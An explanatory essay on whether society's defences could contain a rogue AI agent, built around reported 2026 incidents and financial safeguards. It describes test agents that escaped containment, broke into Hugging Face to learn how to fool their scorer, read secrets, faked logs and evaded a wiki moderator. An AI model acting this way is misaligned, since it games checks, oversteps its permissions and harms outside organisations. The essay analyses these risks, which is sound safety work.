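# Would society's defences limit the damage from a single rogue AI agent?

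## What is the argument that society would contain one rogue agent?

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools, over many steps, with little or no human direction. Businesses use agents to write software, search records, send messages and make purchases. The company that trains the model is its developer. Thousands of copies of a model can run at once, and each copy, working on one task or conversation, is called an instance. Agents sometimes do things that neither the developer nor the user wanted, and researchers disagree about how much harm one such agent could cause. Some expect the harm to stay limited because the agent would encounter banks, backup systems, courts, security teams and other AI systems, many of which already cope with human error and crime.

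A rogue agent is an agent that acts harmfully against the wishes of its developer and its user, whatever the cause. The word suggests revolt, but the definition doesn't require it, and the motive makes little difference to whoever has to repair the damage. In 2026, an agent running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. Headlines called the agent rogue, but Scientific American reported that experts found the reality more complicated, because the agent had pursued a cybersecurity test far beyond what the researchers intended.

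Societal defences are the checks outside the developer that prevent, stop or repair harm: financial controls, backup systems, law, and other people's security teams and AI systems. The argument is that these defences place a bound on the damage from one rogue agent, meaning a level the damage will not exceed, and that this level is tolerable.

### A lapse in one instance, or a goal in every copy

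Whether society could contain a rogue AI depends largely on how many instances misbehave together. Copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers set by training, so a harmful goal instilled in training would be present in all of them, but a lapse triggered by something odd in one conversation would not. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview draws this distinction between coherent misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intent across a wide range of situations, and context-dependent misalignment, which appears only on particular inputs. Anthropic treats the coherent kind as more severe. Such a model could wait for rare opportunities to do great harm, and its instances could cooperate, with one taking a small step that enables another to take a larger one.

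An instance that has merely lapsed has no such partners. To recruit some, it would have to pass on a plan, or whatever set it off, and inside a company the available channels are mostly written ones that staff and monitoring software also read. Anthropic judged that if such material reached hundreds of instances over a few days, somebody would probably notice it. This argument only covers attacks that take days and damage that people can undo. It is also weaker on the open internet, where fewer people are watching. Anthropic rated that route low-risk for Mythos Preview partly because few outsiders were using the model, which would no longer be true after a wide release.

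There is some evidence that AI failures look more like lapses. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether capable models fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by taking nonsensical actions that further no goal. Across the tasks and leading models they tested, failures grew more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning and acting. They expect future AIs to cause occasional "industrial accidents" but to be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. In each of the 2026 incidents involving its own models, Anthropic also found a single Claude instance that made no attempt to coordinate with other agents.

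Rare lapses can still do harm, though. Anthropic expects its pre-release tests to catch coherent misalignment more readily than narrow lapses, because more inputs bring it out. A narrow lapse can go undetected in testing, so lapses are the kind of failure that society's defences are most likely to face after release. If the same trigger appears in many conversations, many instances may also lapse at once without communicating.

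### Four premises

Supporters usually make the argument in essays and leave its steps implicit. A fair reconstruction has four premises.

1. One instance has few resources. It begins with the money, computing power and access that its user gave it for one task. This fails if someone has put the agent in charge of a great deal, or if the agent can gather money, computers or copies of itself faster than anyone takes them away.
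2. Serious harm needs the cooperation of many systems that the agent does not control. A large theft needs banks to pay out, and a national blackout needs many separately run networks to fail. A field in which attack is far cheaper than defence would break this premise, because there a lone agent could do great harm without anybody's help.
3. Those systems have checks, and the checks work on an AI agent much as they work on a careless employee or a thief. The premise breaks if the checks are missing where they matter, or if they suffer common-cause failure: several defences fail at once because they share a weakness.
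4. The checks act before the harm is final. Irreversible actions break this one. An action is irreversible if nobody can repair its harm after discovering it, at any price society could pay.

Evidence for one premise does little to support the others. An excellent record of bank controls supports the claim about checks, but those controls don't apply to an agent that can do its damage without moving money. The first premise also depends heavily on how people deploy an agent. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, named three features of an agent's surroundings that affect how bad a loss of control could be: how critical the systems around it are, what channels it has for affecting the world, and what it has permission to do. A customer-service chatbot fits the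 premise well, but an instance of the same model with free access to a cloud computing platform may not.

### Counting the loss

A simple sum shows where the defences do their work:

loss ≈ (rate of harm × time to stop) − amount recovered

The time to stop a rogue agent runs from its first harmful action until someone notices it and cuts it off. Suppose an agent that handles a firm's payments begins sending $20,000 an hour to the wrong accounts. An accountant notices after six hours and revokes its access, but by then $120,000 has gone. The bank recovers $70,000, so the firm loses $50,000. If the accountant had noticed after two hours, only $40,000 would have left the account. A payment limit of $5,000 an hour would have held the six-hour total to $30,000.

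*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts the measures that change these numbers by where they act in a chain of events. Somebody develops an AI capability, it spreads, its use creates a danger, the use leads to an initial harm, and that harm has a wider impact. Developers and regulators can intervene at the first two steps, and society's own measures act on the later ones. Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or costlier, defence keeps the use from causing the initial harm, and remedy limits the wider impact.

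Their running example is a criminal who uses AI to write deceptive emails to a company's staff. The company can avoid the attack by making its employees' contact details hard to find. It can defend itself by training staff and by letting very few people open the most sensitive files. It can prepare a remedy by keeping some false documents on its servers, so that a thief cannot trust what he has stolen. In the payments example, avoidance would mean never giving the agent the account. The hourly limit and the watchful accountant are defence, and the clawback is remedy. Bernardi and colleagues meant the scheme to help people find measures, and made no claims about how well any particular measure works.

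The calculation assumes that harm builds up at a fairly steady rate, but some harms happen all at once and others accelerate. An agent that deletes a firm's only copy of its records does all the damage in a second. An accountant who noticed sooner would save nothing, and only the amount recovered would still matter. If the misdirected payments instead doubled every hour, from $20,000 in the first hour to $640,000 in the sixth, the total would be $1.26 million rather than $120,000, and a seventh hour would add more than the previous six combined. An agent that copies itself could cause harm that grows this way. Even a short delay would then add greatly to the damage, and defences that seem adequate against steady losses may be far too slow.

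### Typical damage and the worst case

"The damage would be limited" can mean that most incidents would do limited damage, or that every incident would, including one in which several things go wrong together. The first claim is weaker and much easier to support.

The gap matters because rare events can account for most of the total loss. Suppose 999 incidents cost $50,000 each and one costs $1 billion. That one disaster accounts for about 95% of all the money lost, but anyone who studied only a handful of the incidents would probably miss it and conclude that rogue agents are a nuisance.

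A clean record doesn't rule the disaster out either. If 20 incidents have all ended without catastrophe, the true catastrophe rate could still be almost 14% per incident, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even this figure assumes that the next incident will resemble the previous ones. The think tank CNAS (2026) raised that objection after the Hugging Face breach, arguing that capabilities and autonomy are growing quickly and nothing guarantees that the next incident will end the same way. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) adds that a very small failure rate still yields many failures when people use a system millions of times, and that a failure that replicates can spread to other systems. Each additional failure is another chance for the billion-dollar case to occur.

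Anthropic makes a similar distinction, arguing separately about reversible and irreversible threats, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's account of the company's August 2026 risk report. For most reversible threats, the company argues that a misbehaving model would probably try more than once, that some attempts would happen where monitoring covers them, and that staff would detect at least one and then limit the harm. This argument relies on repeated attempts, so it doesn't carry over to irreversible actions, where catching a later attempt can't undo the harm from an earlier success.

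### The case from "normal technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest case for relying on society's defences in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI with earlier general-purpose technologies and focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, where other writers focus on intelligence. They argue that humans would lose control of AI in two steps. AI systems would first gain power as they became more capable, and would then act against human interests. Much alignment research tries to make powerful systems benign, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining that much power.

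Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think the main defence against misaligned AI lies "downstream" of the model. Their argument starts from criminal misuse. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, so the effective protections are mail filters, browser warnings, secure operating systems and trained staff. These protections don't depend on who wrote the email or why, so a filter that stops a criminal's message should also stop a rogue agent's. Narayanan and Kapoor expect better cybersecurity and sturdier infrastructure to protect against both. For consequential decisions, they also count on existing institutional controls, such as financial controls and safety regulation.

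Narayanan and Kapoor also borrow from safety engineering. Under the rule of least privilege, a program gets only the access its task requires, which limits the resources available to each instance. Circuit breakers halt operations when a measurement passes a set threshold, so a system can be stopped sooner. Reversible designs let people undo what a system has changed. They add that AI itself is useful for defence, which is a separate claim with its own difficulties.

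Another part of the argument is that organisations adopting AI would shut down a misbehaving agent long before trusting it with anything important. For example, a robot that shoplifted because its owner asked for paperclips "as quickly as possible" would be shut down immediately. This is persuasive for agents that misbehave often, but much less so for those that rarely do. An agent that fails badly once in 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of completing a 1,000-task trial without a bad failure, yet it would fail badly about a hundred times over a million real tasks. Later defences would have to deal with the rare failures that this kind of screening misses.

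Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour a policy of resilience, meaning a system's capacity to deal with harm. Building resilience involves acting beforehand to limit the damage when something goes wrong, and spreading that work among many organisations. They contrast this with nonproliferation, which would confine powerful AI to a few trusted actors. They argue that if many applications rely on one model, a flaw in that model exposes them all, much as computer worms spread through the world's Microsoft Windows machines in the 2000s.

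This argument does not prove anything about the worst case, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim in "AI as Normal Technology" that it does. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They do not consider military AI. They concede that an agent in control of almost every consumer device might cause catastrophic data loss, but they blame the concentration of power that would make this possible. They also raise the case of an agent that escapes from a minor company and copies itself, and defer it to their discussion of misalignment. That discussion covers over-literal goals and deception but does not return to copying, which is the harder problem for anyone who wants to limit the damage from what began as one instance.

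In *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation of the same thesis, Narayanan summed up society's readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track." The pair's next essay on the subject, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), is less optimistic. They still think resilience is the better policy, and their main precedent is the internet, where society responded to worms and viruses with bug bounties, safer browsers and faster patching, without restricting access to computers. But they note that attackers had the advantage for a while, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They accept that attackers don't have to wait for the slow organisational adoption that delays AI's economic effects. They consider schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies under-defended,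 and call the US government's work on resilience "underwhelming". Together, the two essays support the claim that society can contain a great deal of harm if it pays for the defences in time.

### How well prepared society is

Bengio and colleagues reviewed those defences and judged current efforts at AI resilience "uneven and largely untested". Narayanan was a senior adviser to their report and Kapoor was a member of its writing group, so the judgement did not come from their opponents, although the report does not represent every contributor's views. It sorts resilience measures by whether they help society resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt afterwards. Plans for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, but tools for detecting AI-generated content are not, and there is little concrete evidence of how most measures perform when AI causes the shock.

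One reason is a lack of funding, because the benefits of resilience spread so widely that no single organisation has much incentive to pay for it. Bengio and colleagues identified up to £4 million in seed grants from the UK AI Security Institute for protecting societal systems, compared with $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to a group of causes that includes technical work on resilience, but Bengio and colleagues still found the known spending on resilience small compared with investment in AI as a whole.

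There is also a dispute about who should have to cope. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, point out that the companies that deploy agents choose the agents' default autonomy and safeguards, while other people live with the consequences. They warn that "resilience" can become a buzzword that shifts responsibility onto those people.

Measuring resilience is harder still. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, proposed indicators of how exposed a country is to AI risks, how well it could respond in the immediate aftermath, and how well it could adapt over the longer term. They tried the method on Australia, using public data on cyber, chemical and biological risks, and found specific gaps in areas such as medical stockpiles and government cybersecurity practice. But they could not easily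 say whether Australia's resilience was adequate, because they had no agreed standard and no comparable scores from other countries.

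## What happened when AI agents reached outside systems in 2026?

Before 2026 there was little evidence of how well society's defences cope when an AI agent causes harm. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, and by October OpenAI had disclosed many other cases. The useful questions about each case are who noticed the agents, how long that took, what stopped them, what the victim lost, and what the agents could have done before they were stopped. The last question is easy to overlook because, in the two best-documented break-ins, the agents had much more access than they used.

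### The Hugging Face intrusion

In early July OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. According to its August technical report on the incident, OpenAI ran the tests in an isolated environment with some of the usual safeguards switched off to show the models' full abilities. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part. Some of the test's 898 tasks were probably impossible. There were 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves came from this group. The agents rarely gave up on a task, and they left the test environment to look online for another way to get a passing score.

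The agents chose Hugging Face because they inferred that it might host material about the tests. OpenAI describes them as looking for the solutions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the main independent account, gives a slightly different motive. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed that the scorer would check their logs and disqualify cheats. As METR understood it, OpenAI had never built that check.

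METR had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions, far too many for three people to read, so it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that it called "often-unreliable". The two accounts still agree on the main point, that the agents had a narrow aim unrelated to damaging Hugging Face. The intrusion provides the fullest record so far of AI agents meeting an outside organisation's defences, but it is not a clean test of what a lone agent can do, because by METR's count about 700 agents took part.

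Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, dated from 9 to 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* counts 3,779 on Thursday 9 July, 1,135 on Friday, 7,677 on Saturday, 3,892 on Sunday and 1,130 on Monday. The agents spent most of the first two days preparing. OpenAI dates the first confirmed leak from the production systems that run Hugging Face's live service to 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. An agent ran its first command there that afternoon. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Fortune (2026) reported that most of their actions failed, but the failures did little to hinder them, and the successes together were enough to get them further into the systems.

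Hugging Face noticed the intruder before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which would be roughly two to five days after the first leak. Hugging Face's monitoring software uses language models to separate real security signals from daily noise, and it detected the agents from a combination of signals. Staff then used AI tools to analyse the attackers' log in hours, a job that would normally take days. They ran the model themselves because commercial models had refused the material. They closed the holes the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement, but they still did not know whose agents these were. They also changed their alerts so that a serious signal would reach a responder within minutes on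 any day of the week, which suggests that weekend cover had been a weakness.

What ended the attack is less clear. METR found that many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July and that the activity wound down afterwards, but it could not find out why the runs stopped. Hugging Face did remove the agents' remaining access, and when OpenAI came across stolen Hugging Face credentials a week later, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. But the attack may have been short partly because of an unexplained event inside OpenAI, not the victim's defences.

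The agents' access went well beyond the harm they did with it. The table sets the two side by side, using OpenAI's account.

| What the agents reached at Hugging Face | What they did with it |
|---|---|
| 41 production machines, with full control of at least one | Ran commands, read files, collected passwords and keys |
| Several clusters (groups of machines managed together), with administrator-level but read-only access to one and the power to start programs in others | Listed what was there and started programs of their own |
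| Private source code | Downloaded four collections of code, and drafted a change that never reached the live service |
| Private datasets | Copied selected rows and archives, including a 731 MB file from a user's account |
| Keys to the internal network, databases, cloud accounts and staff messaging | Used some to go further in and checked that others worked |

Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site, and it verified that the software it distributes was clean. Developers elsewhere build on what they download from Hugging Face, so an altered model could have spread the damage to people with no connection to either company. The blogger Philipp Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the intruder may still have had the access to change a package, even though no unauthorised package went out.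 The known harm was mostly the loss of confidentiality and the work of rebuilding. The agents made the exposure worse by passing some of what they took through public datasets, where a stranger could have found it.

The agents also affected outsiders other than Hugging Face. They used one company's application, hosted on the cloud service Modal, as a launching point. Modal confirmed that its own platform had not been breached. The agents also stored tools and stolen data in someone's account on another service, which OpenAI has not named. OpenAI found no evidence of damage to that service beyond the use of the account.

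### The warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI had early warnings and could have prevented all this. Around 26 May an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another on a shared internal server and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Investigators traced the activity to the same cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Late on 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the shared server offline. Responders investigated the next day and found that the agents had given themselves administrator control.

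This time OpenAI took the server down, rebuilt it, withdrew a shared password and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the early hours of 8 July agents were on the internet again. The people in charge of incident response had not understood what the messages between agents meant. Better detection alone would not have been enough, because OpenAI's tools and staff had already detected the trouble more than once. Nobody connected the warning signs, and the people who saw them did not stop the tests permanently.

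On 17 July OpenAI read about the break-in at Hugging Face and, as a worried customer, asked the company whether the attacker had taken any of OpenAI's data. Two days later OpenAI received its own alert about unusual activity on the internal server, which at first seemed unrelated. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes how it emerged on 20 July that the two companies had been investigating the same intruder. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about some stolen credentials it had found, and Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

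Cutting off the agents took time even after the alert. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC on 19 July, about five and a half hours after the alert at 12:03. In that time, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's store of passwords and keys, including credentials for its cybersecurity monitoring tool, the kind of tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI reported that it had shut down the research model and related models by 23 July. It then found another, little-used version, which it turned off on 29 July. An outsider trying to stop someone else's agent has fewer options than OpenAI, which controlled the machines involved.

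OpenAI has since aimed to notify staff within 30 minutes when its monitors detect worrying behaviour. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, though it is easier to catch an attack one has already studied. But these are the developer's controls, and the argument for society's defences concerns everyone else's. The episode offers some encouragement about those, because Hugging Face, with no inside knowledge of the models, spotted the attack at least three days before OpenAI's alert and four before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.

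### The Medicare portal

Unlike the agents at Hugging Face, which were taking a hacking test, the agent that broke into an Australian government system had been assigned to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an account based on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then tried the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures on the national health insurance scheme, and found a way to run instructions on the server without an account or password.

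The tabled documents place the breach of the Australian health department website between four and five in the morning on 19 June, Australian eastern time, when it was still 18 June in the United States. That was about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also spoke of June in remarks quoted in SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) gives 18 July, but the month looks like a mistake.

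No one noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI found it only when reviewing old training and test runs, and its security team had written it up by 12 August, some eight weeks after the event. OpenAI told the victim four weeks after that. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating and give the government a full account. OpenAI later conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

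The warning came on 10 September in an email to an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare's systems, checked that inbox once a day and found the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. Its staff began testing the claim after the weekend and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), citing the *Guardian*, adds that the agency first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Albanese made the breach public the next day, New York time.

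The losses seem to have been slight. The agent read parts of some internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server and read it back. OpenAI told Emily Forlini (2026, *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*) that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that there was no evidence it had accessed patient records. The government's investigators had also found no sign that it took personal information. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the information "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since become public, according to AsiaOne. The government closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems.

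None of this was due to a quick response, because the agent had left long before anyone knew it had been there. OpenAI found no sign that it had deleted anything or kept a way back in. If it had tried to do either, it would have had eight weeks before its developer noticed and twelve before its victim did. The delay also left a government server open to any other intruder who found the same security hole. OpenAI knew of the hole by 12 August at the latest, but the server's owner did not, and confirmed it only in mid-September.

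### A German wiki and other cases

From late May, OpenAI's agents also took over DSEWiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers. They used it to swap test answers and discuss how to escape their restricted environment. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports a total of 18,000 messages over six weeks, signed with 3,700 different agent names.

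The wiki's defence was one human moderator deleting pages. According to Willison's summary of the researchers' timeline, agents began dumping links on the site on 24 May, and the moderator noticed and cleaned up on 2 June. Two weeks later the agents returned and made about 13,000 edits in a week. On 19 June they worked out that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and started making backup copies whose names began with ZZZ. The activity stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI shut the agents down, but there was a final burst on 1 and 2 July.

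The moderator detected the agents within nine days and responded sensibly, but this made very little difference because the agents could create pages much faster than one person could remove them. The damage was small only because few people used the wiki. Some posts discussed how to impersonate its moderators and how to plant code that would run in visitors' browsers, either of which could have done real harm on a busier site.

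Smalley and Greig list several milder cases. OpenAI's agents also reached the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and Victoria's state health department. They tried and failed to breach the US Department of Education's website, and they copied the US Securities and Exchange Commission's already public data without authorisation from the staff training them. The Medicare agent had begun at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and OpenAI judged that what the agent had obtained there "seemed consistent with public access".

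Smalley and Greig report that another developer, Anthropic, revealed in July that its agents had compromised the infrastructure of at least three organisations. Anthropic found a single instance at work in each incident, so these cases bear more directly on what one rogue agent can do than the Hugging Face incident does. But they are harder to learn from because Anthropic has not named the organisations, so outsiders cannot ask them what they noticed or when.

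### Contained or merely harmless

| Incident | First to notice | Delay | What ended it | Known loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Two to five days | Many runs stopped for unknown reasons, and Hugging Face removed the access that remained | Private code, data and credentials copied; machines rebuilt |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI | About eight weeks | Nobody intervened | Internal files read; portal closed |
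| German wiki | A moderator | Nine days | Probably OpenAI | Clutter and a moderator's time |

Nobody has reported a catastrophe from any of these incidents. Society's defences may have blocked something worse, or doing more harm may not have served the agents' aims. Only the first explanation supports the argument that society would contain a rogue agent, because a barrier that stopped one agent has some chance of stopping another with different aims. If the second is correct, an agent with different aims may do more harm.

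Some defences did block the agents, though these successes were modest. The Department of Education's website held. At Hugging Face, one agent that had taken over a machine requested a wider view of the cluster and access to its stored secrets, and the system refused both requests. Hugging Face also replaced its credentials, which made stolen copies useless. When the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare kept its data out of reach, the agent researching medical spending moved on to a weaker target in the same country. Protecting one organisation does not limit the total damage if the agent can simply move to another.

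Far more harm was avoided because no agent attempted it than because defences stopped it. The agents at Hugging Face did not encrypt its servers and demand a ransom, and there is no evidence that they tried to poison the models it distributes. In the Medicare case, the agent could write to the server but wrote only one small test file. The agents were working towards a better test score or an answer about health spending, and destruction would not have helped with either. Defenders did not choose those goals, and if the task had given an agent a reason to delete or alter records, it would have had the same access to the server.

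Another case fits neither description. OpenAI found that an agent had replaced trusted software on the company's internal server with a doctored version, so any system that requested the original could have received the substitute. OpenAI found no evidence that any system ran it. The agent certainly made an attempt, but the doctored version seems to have gone unused, and it is not clear that any safeguard stopped it.

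Optimists can fairly reply that gaining access to a system is different from damaging it. Wiping machines or changing a popular model is easier to notice than copying files. Hugging Face might have noticed within hours, and customers would have complained. An attacker who wants money must also get paid, and one who destroys data must destroy the backups too. These incidents never tested the defences against those steps. On this view, the agents got through only the first of many layers of defence, and even there they set off an alarm within days.

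The timing makes this less reassuring. The agents had administrator-level access by early Sunday 12 July, and Hugging Face says it responded the following week. An intruder with that access may need only seconds to run a destructive command, so an alarm triggered by the damage would come too late to prevent it. The outcome would then depend on how much the victim could restore, and these incidents provide no evidence about that.

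The detection record may also overstate how well defenders can catch rogue agents, because these agents were mostly not hiding from them. METR found that the agents did extensive research into faking and deleting their own logs, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained some successful fakery, all of it small in scale. But the fakery was aimed at the automated scorer, and OpenAI likewise saw little evidence that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers. They did leave some decoys, which Hugging Face had to separate from real activity when it analysed the log. An agent that put the same effort into avoiding security teams would probably be harder to catch, and nobody has yet caught one in the wild and reported how long it took.

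### The incidents that come to light

The strength of these cases as evidence depends on how they became public. On 17 September, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reported the first six cases disclosed under a new framework. On 6 October, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive had promised more disclosures, none of them as severe as those already public. OpenAI disclosed four more cases ten days later, bringing the total to 19, most of them from May or June. It rated two of the four as critical, and *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) noted that the company had neither discovered nor disclosed those two until months after they happened.

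OpenAI reported 19 cases from a review of billions of training and test runs, but that total is a poor measure of how often agents go wrong. It includes only what the review caught and OpenAI chose to publish, and a single case can involve one agent or, as at Hugging Face, about 700.

The wiki takeover shows how much a company's decision to disclose an incident matters. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that OpenAI decided not to disclose the takeover because it considered it similar to cases already made public. According to Reuters, the company had known for weeks and stayed quiet while it dealt with criticism over Hugging Face. The public found out because outside researchers came across the posts and wrote about them. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, OpenAI treated Hugging Face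 as a security incident, because it had affected the security of OpenAI and others, and disclosed it within a day. It treated the wiki as misaligned behaviour, for which it had no similar practice of disclosure. No US law required OpenAI to report either incident, as Fortune (2026) pointed out, although the European Commission did receive a report about the wiki.

This selection could bias the record in either direction. Serious break-ins are more likely to come out because victims notice them and complain, while trivial ones may not seem worth reporting. That would make the known cases look worse than the typical one. But investigators find the agents that leave traces, so the record might omit agents that covered their tracks well or broke into organisations with no security team. Those cases matter most for setting an upper limit on the damage one agent could do.

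The sample is also skewed towards models under test. The agents at Hugging Face ran without the safeguards OpenAI puts on its products, and OpenAI later found that the tendency to compromise outside infrastructure can drop more than a hundredfold when it adds the instructions and software its customers use. Ordinary users may therefore see such behaviour much less often. But OpenAI's known incidents came from research runs in which perhaps a few thousand agents misbehaved, and customers will run far more agents than that, on tasks OpenAI did not design and with access it did not grant.

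The published counts also cannot show which developer has the better-behaved models. OpenAI began the review that uncovered the Medicare breach only after the Hugging Face intrusion forced it to. A developer that had no such incident and never reviewed its logs would have nothing to report.

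## Can financial controls stop an agent that misuses money?

Banks and exchanges have long experience with thieves and faulty programs, and a rogue agent could look like either. An agent that sent payments to the wrong accounts would resemble a fraudster with a stolen password, while one that traded wildly would resemble broken software. The break-ins at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal provide little evidence of how finance would cope with a rogue agent, because the agents involved were not trying to get money.

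### The checks on a payment and a trade

Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers, and the agent tries to send $2 million to an account it should not be paying. The bank first checks that the order comes from its customer, using a password or digital key. It then compares the amount with any limit the company has set. Many companies also require dual approval, so a second person has to confirm a large payment. The bank's fraud-scoring software compares the payment with the customer's history and holds it if the recipient, amount or timing looks odd. The recipient's bank is also supposed to verify the recipient's identity before opening the account. If the money still goes out, the company can request a recall, in which its bank asks the recipient's bank to return it.

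Trades go through different checks. A broker's software applies pre-trade risk limits, rejecting orders that are too large, too far from the market price or likely to push the firm's total exposure past a set amount. The exchange can halt trading when prices move too fast and cancel trades made at absurd prices.

| Control | What it does to the loss | Where it is weak against an agent |
|---|---|---|
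| Identity checks | Prevent it | The agent uses its owner's identity |
| Payment limits | Prevent large losses and slow the rest | The agent can split a payment into small ones |
| Dual approval | Prevents it | Both people may rely on the same false information |
| Fraud scoring | Prevents it if the check comes before payment; otherwise shortens the time to stop | The agent can imitate normal payments |
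| Pre-trade risk limits | Prevent large losses | The firm has to connect them to its trading system |
| Trading halts | Shorten the time to stop | They protect the market more than the firm that is losing money |
| Cancelled trades | Recover money | They cover only extreme prices |
| Recalled payments | Recover money | They fail once the recipient has moved the money on |

### A five-second pause in the flash crash

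On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then mostly recovered within about half an hour. The two market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traced the fall to a mutual fund company's program for selling about $4.1 billion of futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The company had set the program to sell at 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. Other traders' programs passed the contracts rapidly back and forth. This raised the volume, so the fund company's program sold faster, as it was set to do. The crash briefly erased about $1 trillion in share value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

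The futures traded on an exchange run by CME Group, whose software paused trading for five seconds when prices were about to fall too far. CME Group testified that the futures stopped falling at the pause and then rallied, while shares, which had no such safeguard, kept falling steeply. CME had an interest in praising its own system, but futures and shares had moved almost in step until then, so the comparison is still useful. The regulators also dated the recovery in futures from the pause. The pause gave selling time to ease and buyers time to return, although nobody could diagnose a faulty program in five seconds.

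Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their level shortly before. Trades below that threshold stood, so an investor who had sold at half price got nothing back.

Regulators then introduced pauses for individual shares. Under the first version, CNNMoney reported, trading in a share stopped for five minutes if its price had moved 10% within the previous five. Similar pauses are still used regularly. On 9 April 2025, when news of a pause in US tariffs caused sharp price swings, CME's software halted share-index futures several times, according to Interactive Brokers. The protection is weaker at the end of the trading day. For the last 35 minutes, CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists only the limit tied to a 20% market-wide fall.

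A trading halt responds to the price, so it works without anyone knowing who or what is selling. It should work about as well on a rogue agent as on a fund selling in a panic.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US shares, had no comparable protection for itself on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had copied new trading code to only seven of the firm's eight servers. On the eighth, a signal meant to turn on a new feature instead turned on an old one that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Engineers had since moved the part of the old code that counted shares already traded, so it kept sending orders after it had bought or sold everything the customer wanted.

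Knight's system made 4 million trades in 45 minutes while processing 212 small customer orders. The firm ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. The SEC's final figure for the loss was over $460 million, up from $440 million in early reports.

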